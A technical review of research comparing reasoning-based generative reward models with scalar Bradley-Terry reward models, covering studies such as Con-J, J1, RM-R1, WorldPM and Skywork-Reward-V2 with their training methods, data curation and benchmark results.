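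Con-J uses hints to avoid groups of judgements that all reach the same verdict. Ye and colleagues sampled eight judgements per pair from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. They also told the model which response was better and asked for a matching judgement, then did the same with the opposite hint. This guaranteed at least one correct and one incorrect judgement for every pair. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the correct judgements, without any reasoning written by a stronger model.

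On held-out pairs about creative writing, mathematics and code, Con-J was right 72.4, 85.0 and 70.1 per cent of the time, compared with 53.6, 63.4 and 61.7 for the untrained model. Without the hints, accuracy fell to 61.3, 77.4 and 68.2. A version trained only to imitate correct judgements, and not to avoid incorrect ones, scored barely above the untrained model.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) also trained judges without a teacher. They applied GRPO directly to 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, using 22,000 synthetic pairs. For the 17,000 pairs based on real user prompts, a language model produced the losing response by altering the instruction and answering the altered version. For the 5,000 mathematics pairs, the losing response had a wrong final answer. On RewardBench, training raised the smaller model's score from 69.5 to 85.7 per cent and the larger model's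 from 85.4 to 93.3 per cent.

J1 copied no reasoning, but its pairs still reflect a prior decision about what makes a response better. Building a losing response by changing the instruction assumes that following instructions is what matters. The judge therefore learns partly from how the pairs were designed, as do models trained on the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues built to correct shortcuts.

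RM-R1 learned from stronger models. Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write judgements for about 8,700 pairs. About a quarter reached the wrong verdict, so the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the faulty reasoning and the right answer and had it write a corrected version. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to imitate the resulting judgements, then trained them with GRPO on a further 64,000 pairs. Other versions of RM-R1 skip the imitation stage but start from models that had already learned from 800,000 examples produced by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

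*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge built on Gemma-2-27B that writes its own principles for the prompt, critiques the responses against them and derives scores from the critiques. It can repeat this several times and combine the scores by voting, optionally with help from a second reward model. Whitehouse and colleagues report that it was fine-tuned on 1.27 million judging examples before reinforcement learning on 237,000 samples. The fine-tuning makes it hard to attribute the judge's ability to labels and its own reasoning alone.

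Other projects need fewer copied judgements or produce them differently. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) used only 707 judgements, written by DeepSeek-R1. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model to write a justification for a given preference label, then used it to add reasons to about a million labelled pairs.

### Where an advantage could come from

Eight rewards for one pair together convey at most one bit that the judge did not already have, because they all follow from the label and the judge's eight verdicts. The judge also generates the reasoning in the samples itself, so a judge trained only on labels gets no more information from them than a scalar model trained on the same pairs. With GRPO it may use less, because a pair has no effect when all eight verdicts agree.

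A reasoning judge can also learn the same shortcuts. Chen and colleagues found that in about 30 per cent of the Skywork preference data, every losing response contained a formatting token that the winning responses lacked. A judge could have earned full reward on those pairs by looking only for that token. The researchers removed the affected pairs rather than relying on reasoning to prevent this.

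If a reasoning judge ranks responses better than a scalar model, the advantage must come from prior knowledge, from computation at judging time, or from reasoning copied from a stronger model. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

If prior knowledge is responsible, a judge should resist misleading labels best where the untrained model already judges well, and do badly where annotators hold values unlike those common in the pretraining data. Ye and colleagues acknowledge the second difficulty. They tested resistance to bias on mathematics pairs where only the preferred answer was correct. GPT-4o rewrote the answers in some of the training pairs so that less formal wording or extra length also predicted the winner. The test pairs had the opposite pattern.

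Con-J did better than the scalar model after this training. In the test of wording, with a third of the training pairs altered, the untrained model was right on 85.6 per cent of the cases where Con-J beat the scalar model, and on 49.8 per cent of those where the scalar model beat Con-J. This fits the explanation from prior knowledge, but a judge that had changed less during training would show the same pattern. Con-J did learn something from the training, since it clearly beat the untrained model on ordinary test pairs as long as no more than two-thirds of the training pairs were altered.

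Computation at judging time should help most when a verdict takes several steps to reach, and more computation should help more. If so, removing the written reasoning from an otherwise identical judge should lower its accuracy. Ye and colleagues trained a version of Con-J that gave only the verdict. It did worse than the full version on the reversed pairs once more than a fifth of the training data had been altered for wording, or more than a third for length. On ordinary pairs, the two versions did about equally well. The researchers suggest that the judge had little to add because the mathematical answers already showed their working. In this experiment, then, the reasoning protected against a shortcut but did not improve accuracy in general.

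More computation did help in other studies, though the gains were modest. Taking the majority verdict of 32 judgements raised J1's overall PPE score from 59.8 to 61.3 per cent for the smaller model and from 69.6 to 70.4 for the larger. Whitehouse and colleagues list a rise from 62.2 to 65.2 for DeepSeek-GRM with 32 samples and the second reward model. They list 67.5 for a scalar model of the same size from the same developers, so the extra computation did not close the gap on that benchmark. Chen and colleagues report steady improvement as they raised RM-R1's output limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens. They trained each model under the limit they tested it with, but all the models started from one that tended to write at length, so the short limits may have hurt them especially.

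Writing out reasoning can also make a judge worse. When Huang and colleagues prompted an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to reason before its verdict, its RewardBench score fell from 68.8 to 58.8 per cent. The score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model hardly changed. Prompting a model to reason may not be enough to make it apply what it has learned about the meaning of accuracy.

Training a judge to copy another model's reasoning gives it new information. A written judgement from Claude or DeepSeek-R1 contains far more than one bit, including information about why one response is better. If this is the main source of the advantage, the advantage should appear after a few examples and shrink without the teacher. After imitating 707 judgements, Huang and colleagues' Llama model scored 76.5 per cent, up from 68.8, and their Qwen model scored 80.0, up from 77.4. Further training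 on preference labels raised the scores to 84.1 and 85.3.

Chen and colleagues' comparison is the most informative because they trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in several ways. RMB, the last benchmark in the table, covers helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 practical scenarios.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, 9,000 pairs | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
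| Copied reasoning, same 9,000 pairs | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
| Verdicts only, all pairs | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Copied reasoning, then GRPO (RM-R1) | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

The largest gain is on RMB, and most of it is already present after the copying stage. Chen and colleagues also trained the judge with GRPO but without copied reasoning, and report its results only on RewardBench. It scored 90.8 per cent, against 90.9 for the model that learned to give verdicts without reasons, so reasoning learned from labels alone brought no advantage on that benchmark.

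Copying does not fully explain the result either. When the researchers followed the copying stage with training on verdicts only, the RMB score was 65.4, about the same as without copying. The model seems to have benefited from its teachers only while it kept writing out its reasoning.

J1 shows that a judge can improve a great deal without a teacher model. Whitehouse and colleagues tested the larger J1 model on JudgeBench, counting a verdict as correct only if it was right with the responses in both orders. It scored 60.0 per cent, while a model with the same base trained on 800,000 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces scored 46.0. Those traces were for general reasoning rather than judging, so the comparison does not show how much training on a teacher's judgements would have helped.

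Small differences in these tables may be due to chance. Whitehouse and colleagues tried penalising J1's wrong verdicts as well as rewarding its right ones. Its score rose by 2.9 points on JudgeBench and fell by 6.3 on an instruction-following test with only 205 pairs. But GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so rewards of 1 and −1 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. Changes of this size are probably chance variation between training runs, unless the implementation treated some outputs differently.

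### Reasoning as a hidden variable

Statisticians call an unobserved step, such as the reasoning that connects a pair to its label, a hidden, or latent, variable. If x is the prompt with its two responses, z a possible piece of written reasoning and y the verdict, then

p(y|x) = sum over z of p(z|x) × p(y|x, z)

The judge's overall probability of giving a verdict is the average of its probabilities after each rationale it might write, weighted by how likely each rationale is. Ye and colleagues use this formula to argue that reasoning reduces the effect of a bias in the labels, because training has to account for the rationale as well as the verdict.

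When a dataset includes written rationales, as in the method of Wang, Mu and colleagues, z is known and the judge can learn the two factors separately. With labels alone, training has to use the sum over all possible rationales. Developers sample a few because there are too many to add up.

Feng, He and colleagues (2025) build their training method on this idea in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*. They call rewards for matching verdicts a heuristic, because such rewards treat a preference like the correct answer to an arithmetic problem. Their judge scores each response separately. It writes some reasoning, and the score is the probability it then gives to "Yes" when asked whether the response is good. The method averages this probability over four samples per response. If the averages are 0.6 for the winner and 0.2 for the loser, the predicted probability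 of the label is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. As in the Bradley-Terry loss, the size of the update is proportional to the remaining 0.25.

With Llama 3.2 3B as the base, this judge beat a scalar model trained on the same pairs by 1.3 percentage points on helpfulness and harmlessness, 2.7 on instruction-following and 4.4 on mathematics. The judge received no reasoning from a stronger model, so the gain must come from the base model's prior knowledge or from the extra computation used in reasoning. The gain was largest in mathematics, which suggests computation. When the researchers gave the scalar model reasoning written by the untrained base model, its scores changed by less than one point. Without the weighting that favours badly ranked pairs, the judge's accuracy in mathematics fell from 81.6 to 62.1 per cent, well below the scalar model's 77.2.

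Feng and colleagues also report that judges trained with GRPO to match labels did substantially worse than scalar models. The published RM-R1 with 7 billion parameters scored 55.0 per cent on their mathematics pairs, close to guessing. Chen and colleagues found that the corresponding model scored 67.0 on the mathematics part of RM-Bench, so the poor result may depend partly on the choice of pairs or the test settings. Still, how a judge learns from labels can evidently matter as much as whether it reasons.

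The formula also explains why a correct verdict need not come from correct reasoning. Suppose response A is both more accurate and longer than B, and the annotators chose it for its accuracy. The judge argues from accuracy 30 per cent of the time and then picks A with probability 0.95. Half the time it argues from length and picks A with probability 0.9. In the remaining 20 per cent it argues from politeness and picks A with probability 0.1. The total probability of A is

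0.3 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.755

About 60 per cent of the correct verdicts come from the argument about length, and they receive the same reward as those based on accuracy. If the judge were only choosing among these three arguments, the first training step would strengthen the argument about length the most, because the judge uses it most often. Pairs in which the longer response is worse would correct this, as they would for a scalar model.

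A judge's reasoning can also be irrelevant to its verdict. The second factor in the formula, p(y|x, z), depends on the pair as well as the reasoning, so the judge can reach a verdict from the responses without using the reasoning. Ye and colleagues give an example in which soldiers have five days to build 2,000 metres of line and average 350 metres a day for the first three. The two responses calculate how much they must build on each of the remaining two days. One wrongly gives 700 metres, and the other correctly gives 475. Con-J chose the correct answer, but its rationale described the wrong one as "straightforward and accurate" and did not mention the error.

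Even in the sickle-cell judgement, RM-R1 wrongly marked response A down for listing vision loss. The disease is known to damage the retina, which can cause loss of sight. The verdict matched the label, so this reasoning would have earned full reward in training.

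## The case that pairwise labels are enough with good data

A scalar reward model starts from the same kind of pretrained network as a judge, so the argument from prior knowledge applies to it too. If the network already represents whether a response is accurate, evasive or off the subject, a pairwise label only has to indicate that the accurate response was preferred. On this view, the labels select among meanings the network learned in pretraining, which takes far less information than teaching those meanings from scratch. The reward models in Tien and colleagues' robot experiments had not learned any such meanings beforehand.

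Defenders of pairwise labels can therefore accept that scalar models learn shortcuts and still deny that written reasons are the solution. They blame the shortcuts on the choice of pairs and the quality of the labels, and developers can improve both while still recording only which response was preferred.

### How one label changes other scores

Let h(y) be the network's internal state after it has read a prompt and a response y, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. The output layer has a list of weights u, one for each number. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, so the score is the inner product u · h(y).

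Suppose that training changes only the output layer. For one labelled pair, the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the weights is

−(1 − P) × [h(preferred) − h(rejected)]

where P is the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice. A training step moves the weights against this slope by a step size η, so the new weights are

u + η(1 − P) × [h(preferred) − h(rejected)]

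and the score of any response y, to any prompt, changes by

η(1 − P) × h(y) · [h(preferred) − h(rejected)]

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) derive this result in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* The words of the response enter the formula only through h(y), so a response gains reward if its internal state resembles the winner's more than the loser's, even if it shares no words with either.

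Suppose a network's internal state has only two numbers, the first for accuracy and the second for length. In a labelled English pair, the preferred response is (0.9, 0.2) and the rejected one is (0.1, 0.2), so the difference is (0.8, 0). If the weights start at zero, P is 0.5, and with a step size of 1 the multiplier η(1 − P) is also 0.5. An accurate French response to a different question might be (0.9, 0.5). Its score rises by 0.5 × 0.72, or 0.36, while the score of an inaccurate response of the same length, (0.1, 0.5), rises by only 0.04. The one English label raises the accurate French answer's score more because pretraining put accurate answers in both languages close together.

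Shortcuts can gain credit in the same way. If the preferred response had also been longer, say (0.9, 1.0) against (0.1, 0.2), the difference would be (0.8, 0.8). A short accurate response and a long inaccurate one would then both gain 0.44. The formula explains how a label can affect the scores of responses outside its own pair, but whether it affects the right ones depends on how the network represents them and on what else differed between the two labelled responses.

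Developers usually train the whole network rather than just the output layer, which adds terms that depend on the network's design. Razin and colleagues left these terms out of the derivation but trained all the parameters in their experiments, and the results still followed the predicted pattern.

### Paraphrase, translation and new subjects

Those experiments compared scalar models with implicit reward models. These come from DPO training, and their score for a response is

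β × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

where β is a constant. The two kinds can share the same network, pairs and Bradley-Terry loss, and differ only in how they compute the score.

An implicit model depends much more on exact wording than a scalar model does. Training can raise the probability of one word at a given point only by lowering the probability of others, and the most likely alternatives often mean the same thing, so rewarding "certainly" can penalise "of course". Razin and colleagues prove that, for single-token responses and a frozen network, an implicit model never does better than chance on tokens absent from training. A scalar model can rank such responses correctly if the network's internal states separate good responses from bad ones.

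They first tested this on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained both scalar and implicit models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked these responses perfectly, even under new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the scalar models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2 per cent of the time.

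The larger experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set of reward models was trained on UltraFeedback, and the other on RewardMATH, a collection of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. For the UltraFeedback models, the reworded test consisted of held-out responses that GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and the new subjects were mathematics and code. For the RewardMATH models, the reworded test was the mathematics part of RewardBench, and the new subjects were code and general chat.

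| Training data | Test data | Scalar | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New subjects | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Reworded | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New subjects | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The scalar models were more accurate on reworded responses in both settings. After training on UltraFeedback, though, their accuracy fell 8.7 points on paraphrased and translated responses, compared with 4.4 for the implicit models, so they led there only because they started higher. The RewardMATH results are better evidence of robustness because the two kinds of model were level on familiar data but 47 points apart on the reworded test.

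The scalar models lost their advantage when the subject changed. Those trained on UltraFeedback did ten points worse than the implicit ones on mathematics and code, and those trained on RewardMATH were close to chance on chat and code. The formula allows for this, because the direction that separates correct proofs from incorrect ones may have little to do with what makes a reply to an ordinary request better. Razin and colleagues leave it to later work to explain why implicit models sometimes do better on new subjects.

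They also tested a simple generative model, which is asked whether a response to a prompt is good and uses its probability of answering "Yes" as the score. Training raises the probability of "Yes" for preferred responses and of "No" for rejected ones. Here too, a training step affects other responses mainly through their internal states. Like the scalar models, these models ranked every paraphrase correctly in the agreement test, and they were more robust to rewording than implicit models in the larger experiment. Giving the verdict as a word instead of a number therefore made little difference. If a reasoning judge generalises better than a scalar model, this result suggests that the cause is its reasoning or its training rather than its text output.

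Another of their experiments is relevant to the idea that a judge should solve a problem before marking it. The researchers used pairwise labels to train Pythia-1B, a small language model, to read a description of a network of points and recognise a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding such a route is believed to be much harder than checking one. On new networks, scalar models picked the valid route 98.0 per cent of the time and implicit models 99.3 per cent. The implicit models, which can also generate text, produced no valid routes. A model can evidently learn from labels to check answers it cannot find, at least where every check follows the same procedure.

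### What comparisons can recover

Statisticians have long known that Bradley-Terry estimates approach the true scores as comparisons accumulate, if the preferences fit the model. Pukdee and colleagues credit a 2025 ICLR paper by Hao Sun, Yunyi Shen and Jean-François Ton with extending bounds of this kind to scores that a neural network computes. These results answer one version of the complaint about bare labels by showing that, with enough suitable comparisons, the underlying scores can be recovered from a record of winners alone.

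According to Pukdee and colleagues, the number of comparisons needed depends on two properties. One is the margin, which is the true difference in score between two responses. A reward model whose estimate of the difference is off by 0.3 will still rank the pair correctly if the true difference is 0.5, but may reverse the order if the true difference is 0.1.

The other is connectivity, which measures whether the training comparisons can tell apart scoring rules that would disagree on the test data. For any two scoring rules f and g that the model could learn, take the ratio

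(average squared disagreement about score differences on the training pairs) / (variance of f − g among test responses to the same prompt)

Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can have. If it is zero, two rules can match on every training comparison and still differ in use.

In the earlier example where every accurate response was long, the connectivity to a test set of short accurate and long inaccurate responses is zero. If the developer replaces a share s of the pairs with reversed ones, and the two kinds of test response are equally common, the connectivity is 4s. That gives 0.04 with 1 per cent reversed pairs and 0.4 with 10 per cent. Since the theoretical limit on the squared error is inversely proportional to connectivity, the limit is ten times lower with 10 per cent reversed pairs than with 1 per cent, for the same number of labels.

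Pukdee and colleagues checked the theory on artificial data with known scores. Spreading the scores out evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy most when there were few comparisons. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, and increasing connectivity helped only where the margins were already large enough.

To study real preferences, they then froze Llama 3.1 8B, trained a separate linear output layer on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, and tested all four reward models on UltraFeedback prompts.

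| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets concentrate on safety and have low connectivity to general requests, which fits their lower accuracy. SHP has the highest connectivity but the smallest margins, and UltraFeedback does well on both measures. Four datasets are too few to establish much of a pattern, though, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of the connectivity.

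The accuracy figures are perhaps the best support for the idea that labels only select among features a network already has. Ten thousand labels contain at most 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, and the network was frozen, so training could only weight existing features. That was enough for 82 per cent accuracy on familiar data and 74 per cent after training on safety comparisons. However, the test labels came from a scalar reward model built on the same Llama network, and two models that share a network may agree for reasons unrelated to quality.

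The way developers make pairs can also affect whether the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences. The model is certain to fit if, for each prompt, the winning response is generated independently of the losing one. Editing a bad response into a good one breaks this independence. The preferences may still fit the model, but Pukdee and colleagues treat a strong violation as a sign that they may not. Developers often use such editing to build pairs that remove shortcuts, so reducing the risk of shortcuts may increase the risk that the model does not fit.

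When preferences do not fit the model, training finds the closest approximation that does, and more data cannot remove the remaining difference. In an artificial test with 131,072 comparisons, predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for preferences that fitted the model and 6.6 points for those that did not.

### Fifteen million forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested bare labels at a much larger scale. They collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, and the preferred answer is the one with more net votes. The voters gave no reasons, and no language model took part in the labelling. The researchers trained scalar models on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, starting from Qwen2.5 networks with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion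 parameters.

They had chosen StackExchange after training the 7-billion-parameter network separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The StackExchange model scored 84.4 per cent on RewardBench, against 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3, and on RM-Bench it scored 75.0, against 72.5 for the model trained on all the boards. It had learned a good deal about ordinary chat and safety from votes on mathematics answers, as the selection argument predicts.

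This result seems at odds with the RewardMATH models of Razin and colleagues, which were trained on mathematics and scored near chance on everything else. The difference probably comes from the kind of comparison used. Forum voters reward answers for being clear, relevant and complete as well as correct, so their votes favour features that also matter in other domains. A label that separates right solutions from wrong ones is less useful for judging a letter or a recipe. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments also differed in network and dataset size.

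Scaling had different effects on three groups of tests:

- On adversarial tests, where the worse response looks good but contains an error or misses the question, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.
- On objective tests, such as mathematics, code and factual questions, only the largest model improved throughout. The smallest improved on none of the six tests, and the middle one got worse on some of the harder ones.
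- On subjective tests, which measure agreement with the preferences of people or of GPT-4, the loss soon stopped falling or even rose. The 72-billion-parameter model was no better than the one with 7 billion.

The adversarial result counts against the claim that scalar models must rely on surface features. Wang and colleagues tracked how the models learned one such feature, length. Early in training, the models were right on 82 per cent of the held-out forum pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57 per cent of those in which the shorter one had. With more data, the first figure stayed about the same while the second kept rising. The shorter answer wins many forum votes, and once the models had learned to prefer longer answers, they could reduce the loss much further only by getting those cases right. Even so, the models' choices correlated more strongly with length than the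 voters' choices did.

Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains the failure on subjective tests. As training continued, length and formatting had less effect on the models' scores, while the people and the language model that labelled some of the tests still favoured them. When the researchers adjusted the scores for style, the largest model did beat the middle one on most of these tests, but more data still brought no improvement. The adjustment barely changed the results on HelpSteer2, a subjective test with trained annotators and strict quality control. The loss on that test did not fall with more data either, so style can't be the whole explanation. The researchers call the matter an open question.

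Forum training was more useful as a first stage, before training on ordinary preference data. The researchers tested this by giving the 72-billion-parameter network the second stage both with and without forum training. When the second stage used about 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, forum training raised the score on the code part of RM-Bench from 60.8 to 69.3 per cent, and agreement with human preferences on PPE from 64.8 to 66.7. When it used 800,000 pairs, most gains shrank to a point or two, and some scores fell slightly. Safety results were mixed throughout.

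Wang and colleagues concede part of the critics' case when they conclude that progress on subjective preferences depends more on better ways of annotating and modelling them than on more data. Training a large network on votes alone worked well where a question had a right answer or one response had a definite flaw, but millions of extra votes did not help where people had to weigh several qualities against each other.

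### Twenty-six million curated pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) set out to provide better annotation. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million after checking and relabelling, and trained eight scalar models with the Bradley-Terry loss and no other change of method. The table compares three of these models with two earlier scalar models, including INF-ORM, which had the best average among open models at the time.

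| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1 | 71.8 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 74.4 | 67.6 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |

The two Skywork models built on Llama 3.1 8B are the most informative comparison because they differ mainly in their training data. Their RewardBench scores are close, but on the hard comparisons of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more attractive style, accuracy rose from 49.3 per cent, about chance, to 86.5 per cent. A scalar model can therefore become much less sensitive to style without generating any text. The same labels also produced very different results in Qwen and Llama models of the same size, which suggests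 that a good deal depends on the base model.

In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs left the reward model no better than it had been with the small starting set. But 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to pass the previous best, which had 70 billion parameters. Changing the loss did not help the models built on Gemma 2 27B, where every variant with a modified loss had a lower average score than the original Skywork model. However, Liu and colleagues mention that when labels contain errors, the Bradley-Terry loss has been beaten by an alternative from Sun and colleagues that treats the task as ordinary classification.

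The checking had two stages. In the first, people verified a set of pairs, and the researchers tested the current reward model on them. For each verified pair, the researchers then searched the unchecked data for similar pairs. They took eight if the model had ranked the verified pair wrongly, and fewer the more confident it was in the right answer. New labels therefore went mainly to the kinds of pairs that the model, trained on the existing labels, still ranked wrongly or with little confidence. After eight rounds, the second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs automatically.

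Many of the public labels were wrong or at least unhelpful. When the researchers swapped the winner and loser in discarded pairs and added those pairs to the training data, the Llama model's average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. People who checked a sample of the swapped pairs agreed with the swap 92 per cent of the time.

### Whose knowledge is in the labels

Language models took part in almost every step of this curation. In the first stage, a language model wrote notes on each pair before anyone labelled it, covering the type of task, how controversial the choice might be, the qualities the user would want, and how to decide between its two responses. Human annotators saw these notes and could use search engines and leading chat models. They also had a language model run code to check it, but the annotators made the final decision. People fully verified fewer than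 500,000 pairs. Groups of language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and later Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, labelled others by majority vote after reading similar examples that people had labelled. In the second stage, reward models from the first stage accepted or rejected most pairs, language models decided the doubtful ones, and people labelled none.

The finished dataset records only the winner of each pair, but choosing that winner often required a person or model to write down criteria, search for facts and reason about them. In an experiment on human labelling that tested the value of this work, the starting reward model had an average score of 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it to 71.4. Labels from annotators who also had the language model's notes raised it to 72.1, and labels from those with the notes, the tools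 and the full instructions raised it to 74.2. All the labels had the same format and held at most one bit, but annotators with more help were right more often and applied the same standard more consistently.

The reward models did more than copy the language-model judges, because the labels needed both the judges' knowledge and a standard set by people. Without human guidance, filtering by language models and the current reward model raised the average from 72.2 to about 74.5 after eight rounds, while the full method reached 83.0. Language models working alone matched the verified labels on only 75 per cent of objective pairs and 63 per cent of subjective ones. People without such tools matched 81 and 76 per cent, and language models that had seen similar human decisions matched 93 and 84 per cent.

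The result is strong evidence that a scalar model can learn a judge's knowledge from pairwise labels. The annotating language models, used together as a judge, averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 26 million pairs. The result is much weaker evidence that the ordinary preferences of unaided people are enough. *WorldPM* is a better test of that, and its gains did not extend to subjective preferences.

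The benchmark scores also don't show how the Skywork models would handle unfamiliar material. The researchers removed training pairs whose prompts overlapped with the tests, but the training data came from more than 40 sources, so few public benchmarks are likely to contain a kind of comparison missing from it. The researchers also trained separate reward models on individual public datasets. The one trained on 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, scored highest on PPE's human preferences, which come from the same site, but its average over all seven benchmarks was well below that of many others.

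Liu and colleagues consider current preference data fundamentally flawed because it ignores how the two responses actually differ, and they worry about what reward models learn as a result. Late in the project they considered having language models describe those differences and using the descriptions to decide which pairs to label first, but doing this for millions of pairs would have cost too much.

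## Which kind ranks unfamiliar responses better when both learn from the same data

Several research groups have trained scalar and generative reward models from the same base model on the same preferences, then tested both on familiar and unfamiliar responses. This separates the effect of design from the effects of training data and base model, which would be mixed together in a comparison between a Skywork-V2 model and a published reasoning judge. The scalar models did as well or better on familiar data. The generative models usually did better on unfamiliar data, although in one experiment the trained judge scored lower than the scalar model on a major benchmark. Some of the generative models' advantage appears even when they write no reasons.

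### Reasoning judges and transfer

Mahan and colleagues built all their models on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained a scalar model; PairRM, an older design that reads both responses together but outputs scores; a model that answers with a single letter; and several reasoning judges. The generative models' scores come from a majority vote over 32 samples.

The strongest judge, STaR-DPO, was trained like Con-J. The model generated judgements with reasoning, and DPO trained it to favour those whose verdict matched the label. A simpler version, STaR-SFT, was trained only to imitate the matching judgements. The table shows the results after training on UltraFeedback.

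| Model | Held-out UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one letter | 52.3% | 60.6% |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 67.8% | 77.8% |
| Scalar | 73–74% | below 78.9% |
| Trained, one letter | 73–74% | 78.9% |
| STaR-SFT | 67.4% | 77.1% |
| STaR-DPO | 73.9% | 81.9% |

The paper also reports that the untrained reasoning judge scored 75.2 per cent on RewardBench. The scalar model, the one-letter model and STaR-DPO learned UltraFeedback about equally well, so the differences in their RewardBench scores reflect how well they transferred.

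Most of STaR-DPO's lead over the one-letter model came from safety. The two scored similarly on ordinary chat, harder chat and reasoning, but STaR-DPO scored 91.0 per cent on safety, where the best model without reasoning, PairRM, scored 81.8. If the four parts count equally, safety accounts for at least 2.3 points of the 3-point lead. UltraFeedback concentrates on following instructions, so the judge's ability to recognise when a refusal is right probably came from the base model's earlier training. Writing out its reasoning may have helped it keep using that ability.

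Mahan and colleagues report that voting over 32 judgements added 3.8 points on RewardBench. This figure seems to apply to STaR-DPO. If so, a single judgement would score about 78.1 per cent, slightly below the one-letter model. A one-letter model gains almost nothing from voting, because its two probabilities already show which verdict would win.

The second training set, UltraInteract, gives stronger evidence for reasoning. It contains step-by-step solutions to problems in mathematics, code and logic. After training on it, the scalar, PairRM and one-letter models all scored about 94 per cent on held-out pairs, ahead of STaR-DPO at 90.2. On the unfamiliar responses in the reasoning part of RewardBench, STaR-DPO scored 87.2 per cent and the untrained judge 76.6. The scalar and one-letter models, trained on labels alone, both did worse than the untrained judge. The one-letter model scored 70.8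 and the scalar model scored below chance. Voting added about 5 points on RewardBench here, far less than STaR-DPO's 16-point lead over the one-letter model.

A result below 50 per cent suggests the scalar model had learned a feature that favoured the wrong response in the new pairs. STaR-DPO also lost accuracy, scoring 75.0 per cent on the other parts of RewardBench, compared with 78.0 for the untrained judge.

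### Reasons written after the fact

Mahan and colleagues also gave the model the correct verdict, asked it to write a justification, and trained a judge to imitate both the justifications and the verdicts. This judge matched STaR-DPO on held-out pairs from both training sets, but on RewardBench it did worse than the untrained judge, whichever set it was trained on.

The researchers suspect that the justifications differed from what the judge would have written on its own. The judge could reproduce them on familiar material, but on new tasks it wrote different reasoning, which it had not learned to turn into a good verdict. Another possible explanation is that a writer who already knows the winner can find something good to say about it without working out why it won, so the judge may learn to write convincing justifications while using other cues to choose.

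Training on a stronger model's reasoning caused similar problems. A judge trained entirely on GPT-4's reasoning scored 62.6 per cent on UltraFeedback and 70.5 on RewardBench, below the untrained judge on both. When GPT-4 supplied only the first round of reasoning and the judge supplied the next two, the scores rose to 71.7 and 78.3. With reasoning from Llama 3.1 70B, the RewardBench score instead started at 77.1 and fell to 63.4 by the third round, while the UltraFeedback score barely changed. Training on copied judgements did help in the RM-R1 experiments, but that judge was then trained on its own reasoning with GRPO.

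### A generative model without reasoning

The experiments in *GRAM* don't use written reasoning. The paper trains scalar and one-letter models on 400,000 examples from Unified-Feedback, using Llama models of two sizes. It tests them on RewardBench and on HHH-Alignment, a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Model | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
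|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, 8B | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| One letter, 8B | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Scalar, 3B | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
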